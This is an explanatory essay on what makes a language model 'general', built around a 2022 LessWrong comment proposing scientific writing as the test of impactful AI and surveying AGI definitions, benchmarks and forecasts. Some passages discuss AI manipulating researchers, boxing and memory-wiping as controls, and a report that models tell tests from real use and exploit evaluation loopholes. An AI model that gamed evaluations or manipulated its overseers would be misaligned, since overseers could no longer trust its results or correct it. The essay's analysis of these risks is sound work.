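# What Counts as a General Language Model, and Scientific Output as a Sign of Impactful AI

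## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, the network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. After training on much of the written internet, the network can continue almost any text. A user types an opening, called the prompt, and the network continues it. Since a question followed by its answer is also text, the same network can answer questions, translate, summarise and write programs. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use software tools.

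People began to call language models "general" because they could do many jobs, while most earlier AI systems did only one each. But people did not agree on what the word required, or on how good such a model would have to be before it made much difference to the world.

In a short comment in early June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, a commenter wrote that the language models of the day were already general in a sense, because they covered so many kinds of task, and that what mattered was how well they did them. The commenter suggested watching for a model that was "human-level or weakly superhuman", meaning as good as a competent professional, or somewhat better than the best individual people but still within what people can check. Such a model should be able to generate a physics textbook, or to write a correct scientific paper from the abstract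 alone. The commenter would call a language model "impactful" once it could do novel scientific research.

The comment appears in the discussion under Kaj Sotala's post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*. Another participant credits the suggestion that opened the exchange to a user called Razied, who very probably also wrote the replies that followed, including this comment. At the time, the claim described something a long way off. *What if we don't need a hard left turn to reach AGI*, an essay on progress in 2022, named the model Minerva as the year's most important advance. Minerva solved about half the problems in a collection of school competition mathematics.

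### The argument around the comment

In his post on safety, Sotala argued that researchers cannot make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind) safe until they understand how it works, and that work on making AI more capable would give them time to learn. Razied replied that this might hold for some kinds of capability but not others. He wanted effort to move away from agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, and towards tools, which answer when someone asks. Developers at the time associated agents with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the ones that turn out well.

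West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, traces the distinction between tool and agent AI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting it. Karnofsky thought people should assume by default that AGI would work as a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that such a powerful tool would not be simple to build, and that it was not obvious developers would or should take that approach.

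Someone in the LessWrong thread objected that a generally intelligent language model sounded like a machine for manipulating people. Razied replied that such a model produces text resembling its training data, and that books and internet posts contain very few examples of anyone successfully manipulating a team of AI researchers. The model would therefore give this a low probability, even if it could do it.

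This premise also applies to science, because solutions to unsolved physics problems are missing from the training data too. If rarity in the data makes a model less likely to produce manipulation, it should also make the model less likely to produce a new theorem. Further training or clever prompting that draws out the theorem might also draw out the manipulation. Razied needs to explain why a model would produce the science without the manipulation.

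He argues that humans evolved to deceive each other and to detect deception, but did not evolve to do mathematics or physics. The human standard is therefore higher in deception than in those subjects. An AI whose abilities rose evenly across tasks would solve deep mathematical problems long before it could manipulate hostile humans who were on guard against it.

Razied's argument depends on the word "evenly". An essay from the same month, *A central AI alignment problem*, starts from a different picture, in which a single system generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology together. On that view, there would be no long period in which the system was brilliant at physics but bad at deception. Later evidence does not fit either account neatly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts for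 some 30 governments, found that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also found that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments on influence. So persuasion had not fallen far behind mathematics. But Razied's argument was about deceiving an engineer who expects a trick, which is much harder than persuading a reader in an experiment.

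A language model of the 2022 kind writes its continuation and stops. To control it, its operators can keep it in a "box", cut off from the outside world, and wipe its memory after every question so that it cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next. Razied did not think this would work at every level of ability. At very high levels, he worried about mesa-optimisers, networks that develop goals of their own during training. His conclusion covers only the weakly superhuman model, which he thought would be a great tool to have "while still not ending the world right away".

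He contrasted this with an open-ended reward maximiser that learns by acting in the physical world. Such a system has an incentive to learn any ability that increases its reward, including every ability of the language model. It will learn to manipulate without being taught if manipulation increases its reward. This is why Razied wanted a taboo on systems that act on the physical world.

Much of the contrast has since disappeared, as critics of tool AI predicted. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that systems confined to giving information would be less intelligent, less efficient and less commercially valuable than systems that act, so there would always be pressure to turn tools into agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* makes the same prediction with less theory, saying that people will build agents anyway because machine-learning researchers love making things. Another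 participant in Sotala's thread thought a giant language model by itself seemed unlikely to run out of control, since its only objective is to predict the next token, and that the danger would begin when somebody tried to make it into an agent.

A language model can be made into an agent by connecting it to a program called a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as "search the web" or "run this code". The model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. The harness also keeps notes when the record grows too long for the model to read at once, and controls when the process stops. The term "language model" now often refers to the model and harness together. *Robot-Use Agents*, for example, uses "LLM" for agents such as Claude, which grew out of language models and also handle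 material other than text. The essay suggests that such agents may soon operate any physical robot as they now operate any digital tool, although less reliably than purpose-built robotic systems. That would join the two things Razied wanted to keep apart.

The 2022 safety argument therefore does not apply unchanged to the systems of 2026, which have tools and memory and have often been trained with reinforcement learning. The proposal about generality and science does not depend on that argument, so it can be judged separately.

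### Range and level

Razied's comment combines three questions: what makes a model general, how good it must be to have an impact, and whether scientific writing is the right place to look for that impact. A person can accept Razied's answer to any one and reject the others.

He treats generality as range, the number of different kinds of task a system can do. He treats level separately, as how well the system does a given task compared with people. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it has a very high level over a tiny range. A ten-year-old can read, add, give directions, explain a joke and play chess badly, so the child has an enormous range but a modest level nearly everywhere. A current language model resembles the child in range, at least for work that can be done at a computer, but its level changes sharply from task to task. Bengio and colleagues call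 this "jagged". The same systems that answer expert questions in science can fail to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic mistake in a long piece of work.

Whether a model is "human-level" depends on the task and on which human it is compared with. Changing the task can reverse the verdict. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* compares humans and models at guessing how a text continues, which is the task language models learn in training. According to the paper, people with a few more hours of practice might beat the smaller models of about 2017, but not modern ones. Language models were superhuman at this task before anyone asked them to write a physics paper, and that had little impact.

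Which human the model is compared with matters as much. Most adults could not write a sound physics textbook, so a model that failed to write one might still match them in most things. To succeed, it would have to match an experienced university physicist. Razied's examples set the bar well above "human-level" in the everyday sense, which may be what he intended, since he was asking about impact. A model can therefore meet his standard for being general for years without meeting his standard for being impactful.

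On a rival view, the range of tasks a system can do is the wrong measure of generality. A system could handle thousands of tasks because its training data covered them, and still fail on a problem unlike any of those. People who hold this view will not accept that the models of 2022 were general. Original science appeals to them for another reason, as evidence that a model can cope with something new.

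### Scientific writing as the test

The comment's three examples differ enough that a model might manage one long before another, though the comment treats them as a single threshold. A textbook sets out what physicists already know, and the difficulty is getting hundreds of pages right and in a sensible order. Novel research has to contain something that nobody knew. Writing a paper from its abstract falls somewhere in between, because the abstract usually states the result, but the model has to work out how to reach it.

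Researchers usually measure models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The competition problems that Minerva attempted are one example. Each has a known answer, so a program can mark thousands of attempts in minutes. Benchmarks allow fair comparisons between models and from one year to the next. Their most obvious weakness is that the questions can end up in the training data. The textbook test and the paper test work differently. A textbook has no answer key, so someone who knows physics has to read it.

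Both tests depend heavily on the word "correct", for a reason given in Sotala's post. InstructGPT, a model of that year, would produce confident nonsense when asked about topics it had not learned, and readers compared it to a student bluffing through an exam. Sotala also described an argument that this fault might be permanent, because people can reward a model only for answers that look good to them. According to the argument, rewarding such answers also favors correct ones up to a point, but under enough pressure it stops doing so. One objection was that this proves too much, since people also reward each other for seeming friendly, and yet some people really are friendly. That is a fair objection to the idea that models must always bluff, but the practical difficulty remains that a physics manuscript can look right to everyone except the specialist who works through it line by line.

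### What forecasters and lawmakers need

A forecaster needs a question that resolves, meaning that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on what happened. Razied's later use of the idea shows how hard that is. In 2022 he had treated scientific output as the sign of a useful tool, but he later treated it as a sign that catastrophe was close. In comments that LessWrong collects under *All of Razied's Comments + Replies*, he proposed an explicit test of his expectations. If an AI could write non-trivial scientific papers in physics and mathematics, and humanity was still alive six months later, he would put the chance of AI destroying humanity below one per cent.

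One commenter immediately objected that "non-trivial" in the test is vague. Razied agreed and proposed requiring papers that build on one another coherently instead. When someone suggested that a case had already occurred, he rejected it because the paper was in neither mathematics nor physics and the model had help from an explicit database. The original wording limited the test to mathematics and physics but did not rule out help from a database. He had also come to think that a large volume of merely adequate papers would be enough. Another commenter questioned what the outcome could show even if everyone agreed on it, since six uneventful months would rule out only the fastest kinds of disaster. A usable version of the question would have to specify in advance what counts as non-trivial, what help the model may have, how many attempts it gets and who judges the result.

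Lawmakers need a definition that covers the systems they are worried about and excludes the rest, and they need it early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their definition of general-purpose AI covers models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. It is based on range, as the EU's legal definition largely is. Range is fairly easy to establish, but using it alone would include a small chatbot that does many things badly and exclude a specialised program that does one dangerous thing very well.

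Adding a requirement about level would sort these cases better, but someone would then have to measure the level before the model is released. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company must also know which duties apply to it while it is still deciding whether to release the model, and it cannot determine that from a physics manuscript that no physicist has read yet.

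## Generality as the range of tasks a model can do

Until about 2018, a company that wanted software to translate French and summarise the news usually trained two systems, each on thousands of worked examples of its task. The case for calling language models general starts from the discovery that a single network could attempt both tasks without being trained on either.

Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described this kind of generality in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2. They trained the model to predict the text of about eight million web pages, then tested it on tasks for which they had given it no examples. To get a summary, they pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:", the abbreviation people online put before a short version of a long text. The model wrote a rough summary that scored barely better on the usual measure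 than three sentences picked at random from the article. It did much better at answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples from the same test.

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, which came out a year earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave it new tasks by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, with no further training. After seeing some sums, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about four times in five. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have copied most of its answers. But when they asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

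Razied's 2022 comment was about broad but patchy models like this. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the field's standard textbook, went further in a *Noema* essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading models were general in the topics they could discuss, the tasks they could do, the languages they knew, the kinds of input they could take (images and sound as well as text) and their ability to follow new instructions. They admitted that the models had many flaws, but compared the models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

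Generality is less precisely defined for intelligence than for computers, which limits the comparison between them. A general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and Alan Turing proved theorems about machines of this kind. In the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran writes that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but that it isn't clear he would have applied it to intelligence.

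### The February 2026 argument

The fullest version of the breadth argument is a comment published in *Nature* on 2 February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work between them on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They began from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, they define this more exactly. A system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They judge how much is enough by clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

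Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that the four authors do not require a general model to be perfect, master every subject, think like a human or exceed human abilities. They group the evidence into three tiers. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four authors hold that the best language models already satisfy the lower two tiers.

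They argue mainly that people and language models should be judged by the same standard. People judge whether a colleague understands a problem from what she says and does, with far less evidence than anyone now has about language models. If a critic required a general intelligence to revolutionise physics, almost every physicist would fail the test. They therefore put discovery in a tier above general intelligence. Razied's proposal also keeps novel research separate from generality.

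Several philosophers on Daily Nous thought Chen and colleagues had applied their own definition unevenly. Daniel Story noticed that they begin with the tasks humans can do, but dismiss the requirement as bias towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body. If human abilities set the standard, a defender can't exclude some of them on the grounds that they are specific to humans. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a hand is not a cognitive task, and most definitions since have left physical skill out. But then whether a model counts as general will depend on which tasks someone decides are cognitive.

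Will Conner made a similar complaint about independence. On one reasonable view, a general intelligence must form new goals when its situation changes. The authors replied that an oracle that answers accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. Conner thought this assumed what they needed to show. He has a point, but the example works well enough if we only want to know how many kinds of question the oracle can answer.

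The comparison to individual people is also flawed, because people and models have different kinds of gaps. No person can do everything, but an adult who knows no chemistry can usually learn some and still remember it next week. A model may know a great deal of chemistry but keep nothing from yesterday's conversation unless a harness stores it. People excuse gaps in what a person knows, but that doesn't show they should excuse a model's failure to retain new information.

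### Replies about mechanism and about tests

In most of the replies, the critic doubts either that behaviour can ever show intelligence or that the tests have measured enough behaviour.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci took the former view in a letter to *Nature* that April, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). He denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. Scientists do not fully understand how human minds work, so they have no explanation for people's intelligent behaviour that rivals understanding. They do know how a language model works, because engineers built it to predict tokens by statistical optimisation. In his view, this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without any need for understanding. He allows that AGI is possible in principle, but he would want evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

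That standard looks impossible to meet. A computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so even a machine that surpassed every living scientist would fail. Knowing how engineers trained a network is also far from knowing how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

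Tim Maudlin's version in the Daily Nous thread is harder to answer. He imagines an enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible typed input. It would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. So good output doesn't by definition make a system intelligent, and a careful observer should consider everything known about how the output was produced. Salvaggio is suspicious of language models in particular because engineers designed them to produce the outward signs of thought, which makes it circular to evaluate them by those signs.

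Maudlin's table shows that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. It is a weaker objection to defining generality as range, because the table really would do all the tasks. A forecaster or government concerned with consequences would have to worry about the table as much as about a mind. But nobody can test a real model on every input. Observers try a few thousand and infer the rest, and how well that inference holds depends heavily on whether the model works the answers out or has stored something close to them.

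Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on that inference in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They accept that models score well on benchmarks and that some have solved open problems in mathematics. They object to the conclusion because developers train models on material resembling the tests, and performance then drops when the setting changes slightly. In one medical example, models still answered accurately when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they had never relied on those inputs, and they became unstable under minor changes to the questions. In another experiment, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but people withheld judgment when evidence was thin, while the models remained confident.

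These examples weaken the breadth argument more than the look-up table does, because a model that answers medical questions correctly for the wrong reasons has a smaller range than its score suggests. The economic evidence in the same reply is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They find it hard to reconcile small commercial returns with general intelligence, but returns also depend on prices, habits and how fast firms reorganise. Some of the workplace studies they use date from 2023, before most of the models Chen and colleagues had in mind came out.

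### Legg and Hutter's formula

The critics say that recent claims weaken what AGI used to mean, and they point to a definition from 2007. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned range into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment in which it acts, observes the result and collects rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it is smaller for simpler environments. The formula multiplies V for each environment by 2 to the power −K(μ) and adds up the results.

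Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in the 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to the total as perfect performance in 1,024 different 20-bit ones. A chess engine gets a low total because it earns little reward outside chess, while an agent that can learn what each new environment rewards will get a high one.

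Nobody can compute the result, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, and E contains infinitely many environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is entirely subjective, since a suitable choice of language can make almost any agent look good or bad.

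The formula supports the critics in one respect, because it requires an agent to cope with environments that nobody has described to it in advance, which goes well beyond a fixed set of exams. But although it can in principle rank two agents, it sets no score that counts as AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see no evidence that models have met the original standards, but this one, the most precise of them, has no threshold to meet.

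### Levels and grades

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an easier-to-use grid that classifies systems by generality and performance. A system is narrow if it is built for a particular task or group of tasks, and general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at least the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A sixth level, "No AI", covers things like calculators.

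The grid separates range from level, much as Razied did. A language model can therefore be general while performing only as well as an unskilled person, which is where the DeepMind group put ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead says the same proposal places current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and below any level of genuine AGI. The two placements are easy to confuse because the grid has language models in two cells. They were already competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only "Emerging" over the whole range. A reader who looks at only one cell will conclude either that the models are low-grade AGI or that they are not AGI at all.

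Scientific American points out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks count, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure the human standard. So two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is narrow or general.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel tried to replace the line between narrow and general systems with five grades of generality, from an agent that does a single task to one that matches the full range of human cognitive work. They score generality separately from an agent's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings and the complexity of its goals. A system that plays several board games and one that drafts contracts, writes code and plans holidays can then get different grades without one being called narrow and the other general. However, graders now have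 four boundaries to disagree about instead of one, and most current systems fall in the middle grades.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It chooses tasks based on a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving large numbers of people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. Most of the major individual intelligence tests now follow it.

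The definition has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. Each area is divided into specific tasks worth a few points each. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with each area rescaled so that full marks are 100%.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
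|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as remembering a shopping list someone mentioned the day before. Both models produced ideas and associations quickly, but they scored zero for avoiding invented facts and for visual reasoning, such as recognising a shape after it has been rotated. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current AIs are narrower than well-educated people overall but much better at some things.

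Hendrycks and colleagues chose the standard of an educated adult, which people often use when they claim that AGI has arrived, and GPT-5 failed it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) highlights this result and points out that the definition doesn't state whether performance after suitable prompting is enough. A related problem is that a tool, such as a harness that stores notes, can stand in for long-term memory, and a long prompt that holds a whole file of background material can do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide weaknesses. They argue that a long prompt is inefficient and eventually fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated context.

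That seems right for a measure of the model's own abilities. But a person who keeps a diary is also compensating for a weak memory, and an employer might not mind. Someone predicting what AI systems will do in offices should test the model with its harness. The model will probably score higher that way.

The choice of areas also affects the total. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and if the two kinds of long-term memory were merged, leaving nine areas, GPT-5 would score 61%. The paper acknowledges that other weightings would be reasonable, and that its tests are in English and assume a particular culture. It also says that a full score would describe someone highly proficient in every area, a standard most graduates would not meet.

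In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was by then a year old. Later models have scores only on separate benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Its comparison includes OpenAI's own figures for Astra: 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on operating a computer and 41.4% on a benchmark of office automation. These figures are not on a common scale, and they don't show how an educated adult would do or whether Astra has closed the gap in long-term memory.

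The AGI Society also notes that OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem within days of these claims, but that a different and stronger internal model had produced it. This matters for any count of tasks because a company's models can cover a wide range of tasks together even if no single model covers them all.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose one system scores 57% in all ten areas, and another scores 95% in six areas and zero in the other four. Both average 57%, the same as GPT-5.

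| Rule | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 57% | 57% |
| Lowest score | 57% | 0% |
| Pass mark of 50% in every area | Passes all ten | Fails, with six areas passed |
| Pass mark of 60% in every area | Fails, with no area passed | Fails, with six areas passed |

Even and Uneven have the same mean score, but Even is far more general when the models are judged by their lowest scores. Even also ranks higher if a model must score at least 50% in every area. If the pass mark is 60%, neither model passes every area, but Uneven passes six and Even passes none. So someone who thinks generality means having no serious gaps will choose Even, while someone who thinks it means doing many things well may choose Uneven. A company with work in the six areas where Uneven does well would buy Uneven.

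GPT-5 looks more like Uneven. It reaches 50% in five of the ten areas, and its lowest score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with a total of 90% would suffer from a kind of amnesia if it had no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) builds the warning into its scoring formula, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p is 1, the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest score as p falls much further. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (Fourati's starting total is a point higher) to 24%. Even would stay at 57%, while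 Uneven would fall to about 15%.

The idea is sensible, since someone who can't retain anything will struggle with most long jobs however well they reason. The exact numbers are less reliable. A geometric mean is zero whenever any of its scores is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero only because of this floor, and a floor a million times smaller would make it about 4%. Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be unfamiliar. But percentages from different tests can be close by accident, and the comparison covers very few models.

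Whether Even or Uneven is more general depends on why somebody wants to know, so no calculation can settle it. Anyone who defines generality and reports only a total has chosen an answer without saying so.

### How the wording moves forecasts

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two long-running questions about general AI, each with its own definition. In the question about the first "weakly general" AI, a single system must do four things. It must pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, and score at least 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than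 100 hours of play.

The question about the first "general" AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. Finally, it must answer exam questions from many subjects with an average of at least 90% and no subject below 75%. Uneven would fail both the average and the minimum.

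On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed median dates of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general system. Much of the four-year gap may be due to the requirement that the general system assemble a model car. The criteria can also delay a question's resolution for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, which would disqualify it even if it did the mathematics perfectly. Anyone who quotes either date as the forecast for AGI should say which list of tasks it refers to.

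AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and got very different forecasts for two similar-sounding descriptions of what machines could do (Grace, Stewart et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers reached 50% only in 2116.

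The researchers told both groups to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether society would adopt them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The people who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and perhaps a surgeon is harder to imagine replacing than an abstract "task". Or perhaps people count only the parts of a job that someone could write down as tasks, and leave out noticing what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

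## Generality as the ability to handle unfamiliar problems

People who think range is the wrong measure of generality object to any list of tasks mainly because nobody can predict everything that might go wrong in a job.

Suppose two systems can each do 900 of 1,000 tasks. The first trained on 890 tasks and learned all 890, but it can do only ten of the other 110, or 9%. The second trained on 100 tasks, learned all 100, and can do 800 of the other 900, or 89%. Their range is the same, but the second is the better choice for a new kind of task.

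Nobody can do this calculation for a real language model, because its training text covers nearly everything people have written about. Developers also add training wherever they find a weakness. *Large Language Models Are General, But Not That General*, an open letter, accepts that the models are more general than earlier technology, but says that improving their knowledge is more piecemeal than most people realise. Filling gaps one at a time extends the range of problems a model can handle, but doesn't necessarily make it better at a problem that none of its developers thought of.

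In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition. A fair comparison of two learners has to account for their priors (what they had built in at the start), their experience (how much they practiced) and how far the new problems differ from the practice. If two people who have never played anything similar become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

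By this definition, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer with enough practice data can improve a program at almost any fixed task, so a long list of skills may only reflect how much practice the program had. Researchers who doubted that language models were general therefore looked for problems that were easy to reason about but unlike anything in the training text.

### Familiar puzzles with the names changed

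*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, collected some of these problems. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and the ability to do this in new situations. An ordinary computer program has only the first. The author thought that if language models lacked general reasoning, and larger models and better tools didn't supply it, dangerous AGI was at least one breakthrough away. The author found it hard to imagine an AI carrying out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with copies of itself.

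The post's most striking evidence came from blocks world, an old planning problem in which the solver lists the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked, coloured blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group gave models these problems in ordinary English, then gave them the same problems with the actions and objects renamed. The logic was identical, so a solver that worked from the rules should have done about equally well on both. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a follow-up by the same author, reports that the best earlier success rate on the ordinary problems was 57.6%. On the renamed ones it was 0.8% with no worked example and 4.3% with one.

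But the disguise made the problems harder in ways that had little to do with reasoning. One version had an object "feast" another object and used "pain object" as a statement of fact, which is unnatural in English. Another replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits, which most people would also struggle to follow. The evidence on scheduling had worse faults. A commenter found a 14-day trip that required five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16 days unless a day of travel counts fully in both cities. A meeting problem relied on a travel time that wasn't given. The author added a warning to the post.

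Models can also fail at long problems even when they are capable of every kind of reasoning required. According to the post, AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argue that such failures may come from small errors adding up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 15 steps correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

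In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The 45-point gap suggests the names still mattered a lot. But a model that only matched familiar wording shouldn't have solved half of the disguised problems. This result changed the author's mind more than any other.

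### Coloured grids and the 2024 forecasts

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by recolouring the largest shape or extending a line until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and recognising an object are enough to find it.

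Smart people found the puzzles reasonably easy, but in 2024 GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public set, and o1-preview solved 21.2%. Chollet thought that language models had seen so many problems that they could match patterns without reasoning, and that larger models would never do the work of AI researchers. That June, he and Mike Knoop offered $500,000 in prizes and set the grand prize mark at 85%. The LessWrong author made forecasts about the 85% mark and revised them that November.

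| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at blocks world and ARC | 75% | 100% |
| A language model alone reaches 85% before one combined with other tools | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with tools | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) reaches 85% with tools | 75% | 90% |
| Current methods, with tools, lead to original AI research | 65% | 80% |

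A month after the revision, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, and the run cost far more than the leaderboard allowed, so the result didn't strictly settle any of the forecasts. But it came close to the outcome the author had just given a 20% chance. ARC Prize has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so the author had been too cautious about the puzzles despite leaning towards the models.

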